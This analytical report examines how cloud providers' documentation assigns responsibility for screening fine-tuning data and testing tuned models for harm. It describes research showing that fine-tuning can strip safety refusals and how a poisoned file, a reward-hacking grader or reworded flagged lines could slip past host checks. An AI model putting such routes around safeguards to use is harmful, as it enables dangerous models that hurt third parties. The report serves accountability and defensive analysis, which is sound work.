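# How cloud documentation divides responsibility for the safety of fine-tuned models

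## Hosted fine-tuning and the cloud's division of duties

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to change how the model behaves. A bank might use it to make a general chatbot answer in the bank's house style, and a software company might use it to get reliable output in an unusual file format. This training requires expensive chips and staff who know how to run them, so several large technology companies sell it as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the company trains a model on them and gives the customer a private version to use. The companies explain in their documentation how the service works and who is responsible for what, including safety.

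A hosted fine-tuning job involves three parties. The model developer trained the base model, which is the model before the customer changes it. The host runs the fine-tuning job, then keeps the tuned model on its own computers and lets the customer send it requests over the internet. The tuning customer orders the job and supplies the training data. The tuned model can also affect people who sign no agreement, such as users of a chatbot the customer builds or strangers whom someone harms with the model's help.

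Screening means checking data before training for examples that would teach a model to produce dangerous or abusive output. Such examples can get into a file on purpose or by accident. Who can screen the data depends on the arrangement between the parties.

### Who builds, who hosts, who tunes

Sometimes the developer and the host are one company. OpenAI is the best-known case. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives instructions for a service in which OpenAI both tunes GPT-4.1, which it also trained, and serves the result. OpenAI is closing that service. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never run a tuning job, and in July those that had not used a tuned model for 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means January 14,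 2027. Other companies still offer such services. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google opened fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of its own models, to general use on November 20, 2026.

A host can also offer another developer's closed model. A model is closed if its developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, offers OpenAI's models this way. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini among the models customers could tune. Microsoft runs them in its own Azure environment, with no connection to OpenAI's services, and promises customers that OpenAI will not get their training data. This arrangement suits businesses with confidential data, but it also means that OpenAI cannot notice when an Azure customer is teaching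 an OpenAI model something dangerous.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) used to have a similar arrangement for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on its AI platform Bedrock. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed the model. But according to the dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, it had entered "Legacy" status, which stops new tuning jobs, in March, and in September AWS withdrew it from the only region where customers could tune it. Pages of this documentation go out of date at different speeds, so one page may not be enough to settle a question.

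The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so a host can download them and sell fine-tuning without the developer's involvement. Azure's list for May 2026 had four such models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* describes a service that supports gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Hosts differ in whether they let customers download the tuned model. *How to fine-tune your custom model*, from the cloud company Nebius, includes a step for doing so, whereas Microsoft does not allow it for models that customers tune under its standard deployment.

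OpenAI's models appear in every arrangement. OpenAI tunes GPT-4.1 on its own platform, Microsoft tunes it on Azure without giving OpenAI access, and AWS tunes gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock without OpenAI's involvement. A rule requiring the model's developer to screen the training data would work on OpenAI's platform. On Azure it would conflict with Microsoft's privacy promise, and on Bedrock OpenAI would have no obvious way to carry it out.

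### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help in hurting someone. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes how this training fits into the commercial service. The provider first puts the raw model through an expensive round of training, which includes human feedback and teaches it to refuse such requests. The customer then fine-tunes the model, which is much cheaper and typically adjusts only a small part of it. Nobody repeats the expensive round afterwards, so the provider is assuming, whether or not it says so, that the refusals survive fine-tuning.

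A model's safety training may not survive fine-tuning. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Yang and colleagues, which found that a few harmful examples could be enough to undo it. Customers can also undo it by accident. Hossain and colleagues point to earlier evidence that benign data alone can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. Even good screening for harmful examples would not prevent this, and only a test of the tuned model would reveal it.

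In more recent work, Nguyen and colleagues tuned a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with harmful examples making up 20% of the file. As they made the file larger, the model got better at maths and its answers to harmful requests got worse. Because the harmful share stayed fixed, a larger file also held more harmful examples, which may be most of the reason the answers got worse. A 20% share is also probably more than most customers would include by mistake. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on the customer to notice harm, because a customer who measures only maths performance would see the model improving.

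Researchers have proposed many defences, but a host would have trouble comparing them. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 methods from about a year of research and found that more than 60% had originally been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared.

### A job from upload to use

A customer who follows Microsoft's guide to tuning GPT-4.1 on Azure starts with a file of short conversations, one per line. Each contains an instruction to the model, a user's question, and the answer the customer would like the model to give. Microsoft's sample is a chatbot called Clippy that answers factual questions sarcastically. A job can run with ten examples, but Microsoft recommends starting with 50 good ones and advises that hundreds or thousands work better. A customer can read all 50 examples but probably won't read 50,000 old support chats. At this stage only the customer has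 the file, so nobody else can catch a bad example.

At upload, Microsoft automatically checks that the file is in JSONL format (one structured record per line), uses the right character encoding, and is smaller than 512 MB. These checks don't cover content, so a file full of harmful answers passes if it is formatted correctly.

The host could also screen the file at this point, either by reading it or by having software read it. In guidance from March 2025, Microsoft told Azure customers that a job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI seems to do something similar. In a thread on its developer forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user complained that OpenAI had rejected an "unsafe training file" that the user said was clean. Outsiders can't tell from the thread whether the filter or the user was wrong.

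Training takes minutes to hours. The customer can watch several measurements as it runs, mainly the loss, which falls as the model's predictions get closer to the answers in the file, and the percentage of word fragments that the model predicts correctly. These help the customer spot a job that isn't working, but they don't help with harmful data, because they also improve when the model is learning something dangerous from the file. A host could intervene in the training itself, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. Their method first prepares the base model so that harmful examples influence it less, then gives less weight to examples that look harmful as the customer's job runs. In their experiments, this kept models safer and also improved performance on the customer's task. A host would have to build the method into its service, since customers on these platforms do not control the training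 code.

Azure saves a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model, after each pass through the data. It keeps the last three, and the customer can deploy any of them, so a safety check on the final version alone would leave the earlier ones unchecked. Microsoft appears to account for this at least when the customer pauses a job, because the checkpoint then becomes available only after safety evaluations.

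After training, Microsoft stores the tuned weights encrypted, for that customer's exclusive use, and lets the customer delete them at any time. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Amazon stores the tuned model but keeps none of the training data on Bedrock once the job has finished. This protects privacy, but if the model later turns out to be dangerous, Bedrock no longer holds the file that would explain why, and an investigator would depend on the customer having kept a copy. AWS does advise customers to remove confidential material from their data before training, because a tuned model can repeat parts of that data word for word.

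Providers can also stop an unsafe model before deployment by testing the model itself, which is called model evaluation. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories that the company tests after every job, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If failures in any category exceed its threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. Azure has a check at the same point. Evaluation can catch problems that screening cannot, such as refusals weakened by training on harmless data. But it detects only behaviour that the test questions bring out, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a poisoned file can leave a model with unsafe behaviour that casual checks miss.

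Deployment makes the model available for use. On Azure, a staff member with the "Foundry User" role can train a model, but only a "Foundry Owner" can deploy it, so in a larger organisation a second person can review the model before it goes live. The customer can also switch on automatic deployment for OpenAI models, which deploys the model once the training job succeeds. AWS advertises something similar for open-weight models on Bedrock, which the customer can use immediately "without additional deployment steps". AWS may still run its own checks before the model becomes available, but the customer has no separate step at which to reconsider.

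After that, the host can only monitor the model in use. Microsoft filters requests and answers in real time, for tuned models as well as base models, and looks for patterns of abuse. By then, any harmful training data has already changed the model, and the filter can only catch what comes out. If the customer has downloaded the weights from a host such as Nebius and runs them elsewhere, the host cannot monitor the model at all.

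### Security "of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

Cloud hosts already divided security duties with their customers before they sold fine-tuning. A published division of this kind is called a shared responsibility model, and the best-known wording is in AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever they put there and how they configure it.

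Suppose a clinic keeps patient records in S3, the AWS storage service, which holds files in containers called buckets. An employee changes a setting, and now anyone on the internet can read one of the buckets. The clinic is responsible for the leak because customers manage their own permissions. AWS has met its responsibilities, since the data centre is secure, the disks work, and the storage software applied the settings correctly. AWS would have been responsible if a thief had stolen the disks from the data centre.

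Drawing the line there makes sense because many buckets are public on purpose, such as those that hold a website's pictures or a dataset that a university wants to share. The customer can tell these from mistakes more easily than AWS can.

How much falls to the customer depends on what the customer rents. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) uses three service levels from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

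- Infrastructure as a service is rented machinery. A customer who rents a server from AWS has to update the operating system, look after the programs on it and configure the firewall.
- Platform as a service is a managed platform. The provider also runs the operating system and the tools on top of it, and the customer brings an application and data.
- Software as a service is a finished application, such as email in a web browser. The customer mostly decides who gets an account and what goes into it.

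The provider takes on more responsibility as the service moves from rented machines to finished applications. But Microsoft says the customer remains responsible at every level for data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the devices people connect with).

Hosted fine-tuning is closest to a managed platform, because the customer manages no servers and brings little except data. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* repeats the "of the cloud" and "in the cloud" wording almost unchanged and makes the customer responsible for the sensitivity of the data. By direct analogy with storage, the customer is responsible for training data.

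The security model was built to settle who protects the customer's own assets. The clinic is responsible for its records because a leak would harm both the clinic and its patients, which gives it a strong reason to get the settings right. With harmful training data, however, the customer may be the source of the danger, and the person harmed may have no connection to the host or the customer. A customer could encrypt a file of harmful examples, allow only two employees to open it, and still have done everything that cloud security asks of it.

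The reasoning used for storage security partly applies to fine-tuning, because the customer knows what its data is for and the host has to guess. A file full of abusive messages, for example, might belong to a company that is training a filter to recognise abuse. But a customer with bad intentions also knows what its file is for. Knowing the purpose of the data is a reason to trust the customer with a duty only if the customer also wants to carry it out, which was a safe assumption in storage security. Honest customers who accidentally remove a model's refusals are somewhere in between, because they don't want a misbehaving chatbot but some of the harm it does affects other people.

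### What public accountability requires

Two words that sound alike need separating before anyone can say who answers for screening. The responsible party does the task. The accountable party answers for whether it got done. A restaurant can hire a cleaning company and still be the one that the health inspector closes. Public accountability adds that people outside the arrangement can hold the party to it, which matters for fine-tuning because the people at risk are often outside. A workable test has four parts:

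1. There is a named party. "OpenAI" or "the tuning customer" will do. "Organisations should ensure that training data is safe" will not, since each party can take it to mean one of the others.
2. That party has a stated duty. A host that writes "we may review uploaded files" has kept a right for itself and promised nothing. "We check every file before training" is at least something to hold it to.
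3. Outsiders can see evidence that the party does its duty, for instance an audit report or figures on how many files it checked and rejected. A message to the customer about the customer's own job doesn't count, because nobody else sees it.
4. Failure has a consequence for the party that failed, such as a fine, a lost certificate or a claim for damages.

Ordinary cloud security meets most of this test. AWS says that it is responsible for protecting its infrastructure, and it has outside auditors regularly test whether its security works. The consequences for AWS if it fails depend on the contract and the law, but a customer at least knows who is to blame and for what.

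The fourth part, a consequence for failing to check, is the easiest to get wrong for fine-tuning. When OpenAI blocks a tuned model, the customer has spent time and money on a model that won't deploy, but that is a penalty for bad data or a bad result. A consequence for failing to check would have to fall on OpenAI, if it skipped the test and let a dangerous model through.

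## What hosts' documents assign to the tuning customer

Nearly every host's documentation makes the customer responsible for training data in some sense, but few hosts say whether that includes checking it for harmful content. Some give the customer a duty broad enough to include harmful content, some call safety a shared responsibility without saying who does what, and some explain how to prepare training data without mentioning harmful content. AWS does all three across its many pages.

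### Nscale's matrix

Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power for AI, divides responsibility most clearly. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* is a table of 19 "controls", each marked "Yours", "Shared" or "Nscale", with separate columns for running a model, fine-tuning one and storing datasets. Seventeen of the 19 apply to fine-tuning.

Nscale's documentation makes the customer responsible for six areas: "Training data content & quality", account access, the customer's own application code, data retention and privacy, legal compliance, and the tuning job's settings. Nscale is responsible for eight, including the base model's weights, the training machines, and "Dataset storage & integrity". The two share responsibility for encryption in transit, billing, and incident response.

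Suppose a customer's file contains 200 answers that explain how to stalk someone. Nscale has to store the file securely and protect its integrity, which in computer security means that the file comes out of storage exactly as it went in. If an attacker broke into the storage and added the answers, Nscale would have failed in that duty. If the answers were already in the file when the customer uploaded it, Nscale has to preserve them, and the customer is responsible for them under "content".

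Nscale's table has no row for harmful content or for testing whether the tuned model is safe. One row lists "content" next to "quality", so a customer could reasonably think it is about whether the training examples are accurate and well written.

Nscale says it has "no visibility into the substance of these decisions" and so can't take responsibility for them. This is plainly right for most of the customer's rows, as Nscale can't know, for example, which of a customer's employees should have a password. It is less convincing for training data, because Nscale stores the file and its software has to read every example to train on it. Nscale may have decided not to look at the data, as customers with confidential data would want, but its lack of visibility would then be its own choice.

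The shared row for incident response is also hard to apply to a dangerous model. Under Nscale's general rule for shared rows, Nscale provides the capability and the customer uses it correctly. This works for encryption, where Nscale offers a secure connection and the customer has to use it. But if a tuned model starts helping stalkers, the rule doesn't settle who examines the training file, who takes the model offline or who warns the people at risk.

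### Five meanings of "responsible for data"

Part of the trouble is that "responsible for data" can mean at least five things. Take a chain of pharmacies that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on 50,000 old conversations between its staff and the public:

- Quality is whether the examples are accurate and suit the task. Chats in which staff gave the wrong opening hours would fail.
- Rights are about whether the chain may use the text. Staff may have pasted in long passages from a medical publisher's website.
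- Privacy concerns the people in the data, whose names and prescriptions the model might later repeat.
- Security is about who can read or change the file.
- Harmfulness is whether the examples could teach the model to give dangerous or abusive answers. A pharmacist may have told a hospice nurse how to give a very high dose of morphine, which was the right answer for the nurse and would be a terrible one for a chatbot to give to strangers.

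The morphine chat is accurate, the chain owns it, and deleting the nurse's name would resolve the privacy issue. A customer could therefore do everything the other four meanings require and still leave the chat in the training data. The duties can also conflict, since finding that chat requires a person or program to read 50,000 conversations about people's health.

Many hosts also make customers responsible for obeying the law, but a duty to keep training data legal covers only some harmful data. The law protects copyright and personal data, and it bans some harmful material outright, such as images of child abuse. But the morphine chat is legal, and so is much other text that would be bad to train a chatbot on.

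### Duties that hosts give to the customer

Nebius uses the strongest wording. Its *Terms of Service* make customers "solely responsible" for ensuring that the datasets they upload comply with the law and the agreement. Customers also promise that they have the rights to use the data. Nebius elsewhere bans using its service for terrorism, illegal hate speech or "causing harm to third parties", so a customer who uploads a file in order to build a harmful model would break the terms even if every line of the file were legal. A customer whose ordinary data happens to weaken the model's refusals probably wouldn't, because nothing in the dataset violates the law or the agreement.

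The agreement is less clear about whether Nebius may check a customer's training files. Nebius reserves the right to "remove, screen, or delete" customers' inputs and outputs at its absolute discretion. But the agreement defines an input as something the customer submits "to prompt the Models" and defines datasets separately, so this right doesn't obviously extend to training files. Another clause allows Nebius to use a customer's datasets only for fine-tuning or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Nebius could argue that checking a file is part of fine-tuning on it. A strict reader might conclude that the customer has the whole duty and that Nebius hasn't clearly given itself permission to check whether the customer carried it out.

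Nebius may delete a tuned model with three days' notice, or immediately for legal reasons, security concerns or a "risk of harm to the Service". The last of these covers harm to Nebius' platform, so deleting a model immediately because it might hurt people would require a legal or security reason.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states more broadly that customers are responsible for their own and their end users' "data input into" Bedrock, and for the content they generate with it. A training file is data that a customer puts into Bedrock, so on a literal reading the customer is responsible for everything in it, including harmful examples.

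AWS gives the customer a duty broad enough to cover fine-tuning, but the rest of the page suggests that it had the use of finished models in mind. The page describes detection in terms of "model inputs or outputs", meaning the requests that people send to a finished model and the replies they get. For instance, if Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request and return an error. A training file isn't a request to a model, so the checks described on the page apply to a later stage than fine-tuning.

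This wording comes from the edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that AWS runs in the EU. AWS warns that services may differ between regions. The main edition has a close parallel in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Nova Forge is a service for building customised versions of Nova, Amazon's own family of models, and SageMaker is the AWS platform on which those versions can run. Customers are responsible for the content they upload there and must ensure that it is "free from illegal images".

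That duty is unusually concrete, because AWS names a specific harm and uses the word "must". But it covers only images, and SageMaker Inference is for models that have finished training. So in both editions, AWS makes customers responsible for content in the context of using a model.

AWS's general security page for Bedrock, also from the European edition, makes customers responsible for the "sensitivity" of their data, their company's requirements and the applicable law. The duty concerning data is narrower here, since "sensitivity" normally refers to how confidential data is.

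In *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, AWS also asks a customer who receives an abuse report to acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and report back. The investigation covers logs, inputs to Bedrock and signs of unauthorised access. Logging is off by default, so some customers will have no logs to examine.

If a travel company's tuned chatbot starts abusing people because of its training data, these steps will first lead the company to look for a misbehaving user or an intruder. AWS does tell customers to consider whether the problem needs a "root-cause" fix, and a thorough customer would probably check the training file eventually.

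Microsoft comes closest to naming harmful training data. In its transparency note for Azure OpenAI, which explains to customers how the models work and where they fail, it warns that a model can inherit problems from data that "contains harmful content like stereotypes". In its example, a model learns to produce sexist language from a file with gender stereotypes. Microsoft advises customers to "carefully select and pre-process their data" so that it is relevant, diverse and balanced.

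Microsoft is firmer about privacy than about harmful content. Customers "are responsible for removing any PII" (personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers) from their training data. For harmful content, Microsoft writes only that customers "should" select their data carefully. Taken literally, this wording makes removing phone numbers a duty and removing sexist jokes a recommendation. Microsoft's writers may not have intended the distinction, but a customer deciding where to spend its time would notice it.

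The advice also fits some harms better than others. Balance can help with stereotypes, since a file with as many female doctors as male ones is less likely to teach the model that doctors are men. It does little about dangerous instructions. Adding harmless examples to a file of bomb-making instructions makes it more diverse, but the file would still be dangerous because a few harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. The same part of the note mentions that Microsoft also takes its own steps to evaluate training and outputs for harmful content.

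After training, Microsoft also asks customers to test the tuned model on a variety of inputs and to monitor and audit its outputs. The testing advice is mainly about competence. Microsoft's example is a model tuned only on sports that then struggles with other subjects. Testing for that would not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with stalking someone.

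All of this assumes that the customer knows what is in its data, which is less certain when a model wrote it. Microsoft lets customers use one Azure OpenAI model to generate training data for another. Microsoft's note makes no exception for this data, even though the customer may never have read it and it came from a model that Microsoft was running.

Nebius' terms may contain an unintended gap in the customer's responsibility for datasets. They define a dataset to include both data that the customer uploads and data that the customer generates on the platform, but they make the customer "solely responsible" only for the datasets "You upload". Read literally, that clause doesn't cover a file that the customer generated on the platform, although the customer's promise about rights does cover it.

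### "Shared" responsibility without a split

In the main edition of its documentation, AWS extends the language of shared responsibility from security to safety. Its *Responsible use*, which covers the first version of Nova, calls building "safety, security, and trust measures" a "shared responsibility between AWS and our customers". AWS lists the content it tries to moderate when it develops Nova, including self-harm, violence, child abuse, malware and stereotypes. It recommends that customers check outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, and expects human oversight when the model contributes to important decisions.

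Customers can fine-tune Nova, but AWS does not explain here who checks the data they use. When AWS applied the phrase "shared responsibility" to security, it specified which duties were the customer's, so a clinic could work out that it was responsible for a badly configured storage bucket. AWS now uses the phrase for safety without specifying how the duties are divided. If screening is a shared duty in this sense, AWS could reasonably assume that the customer has read the file, and the customer could reasonably assume that AWS has a filter.

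An extreme case is AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock*, which is two sentences long. The first describes configuration and IT controls as a shared responsibility, and the second refers the reader to the general AWS model. That model is the one for storage and servers, so a customer looking there for guidance on training data is back to reading about buildings, hardware and permissions.

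Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, similarly places its AI features under a shared responsibility model for "data protection, governance, and security". Governance could include checking for harmful content, but the term is too broad to make that clear.

In *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, AJ, a security executive at Oracle, proposes a way to divide responsibility for AI. One category, "Security IN the AI", covers how a model behaves and how it handles sensitive information. On rented infrastructure, the customer "carries most of the responsibility" for this category. With finished software, the vendor is responsible for the default safety filters.

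AJ skips the managed platforms between rented infrastructure and finished software, which is where hosted fine-tuning belongs. A tuning customer brings its own data, as a renter of infrastructure does, but has no more control over the training code than a buyer of finished software. AJ describes the framework as a practical lens and not a formal standard, so it would be unfair to treat it as Oracle's official position. The post mentions cleaning training data only to warn that some teams do nothing else and neglect the personal information that passes through the system in daily use.

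Hosts can divide duties more finely. *Public Cloud Instances Responsibility sharing*, from the French cloud company OVHcloud, lists the responsible party and the accountable party separately for each task, along with whom they must consult or inform. For example, the customer both chooses the size of a rented server and is accountable for that choice, while OVHcloud only has to be informed.

This table doesn't cover fine-tuning, but its format would suit the screening of training data well. A row for screening could make the customer responsible for reading the file and the host accountable for whether anyone had read it, or it could give both roles to the host. Either way, whoever filled in the table would have to name who is accountable. Nscale's matrix has one marker per box, so "Yours" has to mean both doing the work and being accountable for it.

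Databricks, a data and AI company whose platform runs on other companies' clouds, goes into even more detail. Its AI Security Framework (2025) identifies 62 technical security risks across 12 components of an AI system and sets out how Databricks and the customer share responsibility for each recommended safeguard.

A separate table from February 2025, covering Databricks' service on AWS, distinguishes Databricks' duties from those of AWS. AWS secures the infrastructure, while Databricks secures its control system, keeps its software up to date and pays outsiders who report security flaws. With an arrangement like this, a fine-tuning job can involve a fourth party besides the developer, the host and the customer, which adds another party that could be responsible for checking the data.

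### Instructions that leave out harmful data

Customers assembling a training file are most likely to have the data preparation page open. In *Prepare data for fine-tuning your models*, again from the European edition, AWS tells customers that their files "must conform to the format" for their chosen model. The limits differ between models, and one set allows 32 to 10,000 training records in a file of up to 10 GB. In one of AWS's sample records, the user asks for the capital of Mars and the assistant explains that it doesn't have one. The rules cover the structure and size of the records and the file types for images, but AWS does not mention what the records should avoid teaching.

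Google's documents assign similar responsibilities to customers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says that customers "must prepare" a dataset and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google Cloud's overview of the service allows up to 10 million text examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both pages describe older Gemini models than the ones Google now tunes. Google's software can evaluate the tuned model automatically, but this is optional, and the metric in Google's sample code is fluency, which doesn't measure whether the model's answers are harmful.

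Google also has a shared responsibility page for its AI platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Google Cloud is responsible for securing the infrastructure and the platform, and for its own compliance with data protection law. Customers have to use up-to-date software images, manage access, secure their applications, monitor for security incidents and obey the laws that apply to them. On legal compliance, Google tells customers "You're the expert" in what their business requires. The page mentions training data only as something to protect. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility*, a September 2025 version of the page, divides the duties in the same way, so the renaming added no duty for training data.

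*Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025), a longer Google paper, covers bad training data and treats Google's data and the customer's data differently. It describes a safeguard called training data sanitization, which means finding and removing "poisoned or sensitive data", and assigns it to "Model Creators". This appears to include tuning customers, since the paper counts fine-tuning as a way to create a model.

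Curry and Beanish write that Google filters out "harmful, biased, toxic, and sensitive information" when it trains its own models, and they present this as a "sanitized baseline" for customers who fine-tune. For the customer's own data, they suggest two optional tools. One finds and masks personal, financial and health information. The other looks for statistical anomalies, such as a sudden rise in empty values, because poisoned data often produces them.

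Neither tool is designed to recognise harmful meaning. A file made up entirely of clear, complete and consistently formatted instructions for making explosives would contain no personal information, empty values or anomalies. Google removes harmful text from its own data but offers customers tools for different problems. The clean base model doesn't make up for this, because fine-tuning can undo its good behaviour.

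### The wording side by side

The table compares the documents that deal most directly with customers' data or with safety. It gives the date of each text where the host provides one. The AWS page on abuse detection has no date, but it names models from 2026.

| Host and document | Date | Key wording | Who has the duty | What the duty covers | Mention of screening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
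| Nscale, matrix | Undated | "Training data content & quality" | Customer | Quality, possibly harmfulness; other rows give the customer privacy and law, and Nscale storage security | None |
| Nebius, terms | Undated | "solely responsible" | Customer | Rights, law, and harmfulness through the list of banned uses | A right to screen inputs and outputs |
| AWS, Bedrock abuse detection (European edition) | 2026 | "data input into" | Customer | Any data, in general terms | Inputs and outputs of models in use |
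| AWS, Nova Forge on SageMaker | Undated | "free from illegal images" | Customer | Illegal images | Automated detection for models in use |
| Microsoft, transparency note | Undated | "select and pre-process"; "removing any PII" | Customer | Quality and privacy; harmfulness as advice | Microsoft's own evaluation of training and outputs |
| Curry and Beanish (Google) | 2025 | "poisoned or sensitive data" | "Model Creators" | Quality, privacy, security | Filtering of Google's own training data |
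| AWS, Nova responsible use | Undated | "a shared responsibility" | Both, with no split | Safety in general | Moderation in developing Nova; none of customers' training data |
| AWS, Bedrock security (European edition) | Undated | "sensitivity of your data" | Customer; nobody for harmful data | Privacy, security, law | None |
| AWS, data preparation (European edition) | Undated | "must conform to the format" | Customer; nobody for harmful data | Format and size | None |
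| Google Cloud, shared responsibility | September 2025 | "managing access controls" | Customer; nobody for harmful data | Security, law | None |
| Google Cloud, tuning instructions | Undated | "must prepare" | Customer; nobody for harmful data | Format and size | None |

The hosts' documents cover privacy and security best, as one would expect from companies that wrote their first responsibility models for storage and servers. If the documents cover harmfulness at all, it is usually through a broader word like "content", which could be read to include it, or through a general ban on harmful uses. None of these hosts explicitly tells the customer to check its training file for examples that would make the model dangerous.

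A host may screen for harmful content even if a page of its documentation doesn't mention it. Microsoft's step-by-step guide to fine-tuning describes only format checks at upload, but Microsoft's March 2025 guidance told customers that harmful content above a set severity makes a job fail. Someone who read only the guide would have wrongly concluded that Azure didn't screen, and the same mistake is possible with Nscale or Google. A host may also have good reasons not to disclose its screening, since a detailed description of a filter helps people get around it. But if a host has never said that it screens, it can stop without breaking a promise, and its customers would have no way of noticing.

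## What the host can see and what it says it checks

A host can promise privacy and still screen training data. Microsoft promises Azure customers that their training data is "NOT available to OpenAI", but its own software scans files before training and rejects some of them. Other hosts also make privacy promises that seem to rule out screening. Nscale says it has "no visibility into the substance" of its customers' decisions, including what they put in their training data. AWS runs Bedrock on a "zero operator access" model, where an operator is someone who works for AWS.

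### Staff, developers and software

The promises concern different kinds of access. With staff access, an employee of the host can open and read the file. With developer access, the host passes the file to the company that trained the base model. With automated scanning, a program on the host's machines reads the file and returns a result, possibly without anyone seeing the file. A host can rule out staff and developer access and still scan every file.

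The pharmacy chain with 50,000 old conversations would have good reason to object if a Microsoft engineer read about its customers' prescriptions, or if the text reached OpenAI. It would have much less reason to object if a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, marked a line as violent and kept no copy.

Zero operator access and Microsoft's promise about OpenAI are both compatible with scanning. Nscale's statement is the exception, because a scan that reported a file's contents to Nscale would give it some visibility into the substance.

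In its transparency note, Microsoft tells customers that their training data is "not available to Microsoft", and shortly afterwards that it has added steps to detect harmful content in training. These statements can both be true if "Microsoft" means the people who work there. That is probably the intended meaning, but customers have to infer it.

Microsoft explains much more precisely how it reviews the prompts that people send to a finished model. By default, software, including AI models, reviews them. Authorised employees may read prompts and answers only if the monitoring system has flagged them or if they are part of a suspicious pattern. These employees look up individual requests from secured workstations and need a manager's approval for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there. Some customers can get permission to switch off human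 review, although automated review may continue.

Microsoft concedes that without human review, its detection of abuse "may be less accurate". It was writing about models in use, but this probably applies to training files too. Microsoft checks those files automatically and describes no stage at which a person reviews doubtful cases.

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* covers other companies' models in the older version of Foundry, its AI platform. Microsoft doesn't share prompts and outputs with the model's developer, but it may share the customer's contact details and how much the customer uses the model. The developer could therefore know who is using its model without knowing what the customer has taught the model.

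### Azure's scan of the training file

Microsoft's March 2025 guidance, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, gives the fullest account of Azure's checks. While importing the customer's data, Azure automatically scans it for four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds any above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, and the customer receives a message that names the categories and ends "Please fix the data and try again." Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

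Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers can't change them, although some may adjust the filters on models in use. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Ayala (2025) reported that Azure had rejected a training dataset for violence, even though Ayala's organisation had permission to modify its content filters. The organisation wanted to tune a model to classify text. Ayala explained that the classifier needed the violent examples and asked whether the permission could extend to the training check.

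Microsoft can easily defend the rejection, since a scan of the text may not reveal what the customer wants it for. That uncertainty hurts customers like Ayala. A host could reduce it by having a person review such cases, but this would require the staff access that customers with confidential data want the host to rule out.

The error message in Ayala's post includes details missing from Microsoft's guidance. It shows a count of 70 for violence, apparently the number of flagged lines, and has a space for sample line numbers. It also concerns the validation file, which holds examples the customer sets aside to measure progress. The model doesn't learn from those examples, so Azure seems to scan more than the data that changes the model.

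Line numbers help an honest customer find a few bad examples among thousands, but they would also help a dishonest one reword the flagged lines and resubmit the file at no charge. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a third-party copy of a helper file that appears to come from Microsoft, includes a script to use when Azure rejects a file. The script rates each row from 0 to 7 in the same four categories and can write a new file containing only the rows that pass. This is weak evidence of Microsoft's official policy, but the helper file covers the models Azure offered in 2026, which suggests that the scan was still rejecting data then.

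The four categories leave a lot out. For example, five hundred convincing emails that ask people for their bank passwords contain no violence, sex, hate or self-harm. The morphine conversation might count as self-harm, or the classifier might label it as ordinary medical text. Azure may also check for more than it lists. According to the helper file, prompts that ask a model to show its reasoning step by step may fail as "model reasoning extraction". That rule probably exists to stop people copying the model.

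Scanning the file also works less well when something other than the file teaches the model to misbehave. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method where the customer supplies questions and a grader. The model tries several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. A customer could combine harmless questions with a grader that rewards abusive answers. A scan of the questions would find nothing, so the host would have to examine the grader or test the finished model to detect the problem. Azure offered this method for o4-mini in May 2026.

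### Azure's test of the tuned model

Azure runs its other check after training and before the customer can deploy the model. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model, using the same approach as for its base models, and measures how often the answers are harmful in each of the same four categories. If the rate in any category is too high, Azure blocks deployment and sends a message naming the categories that failed. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run in this case either.

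In its sample message, Microsoft tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job. This makes sense if the data was harmful, but if harmless data weakened the model's refusals, the customer could read every line and find nothing to remove. In that case, adding examples of the model refusing dangerous requests might work better, but the message doesn't suggest it.

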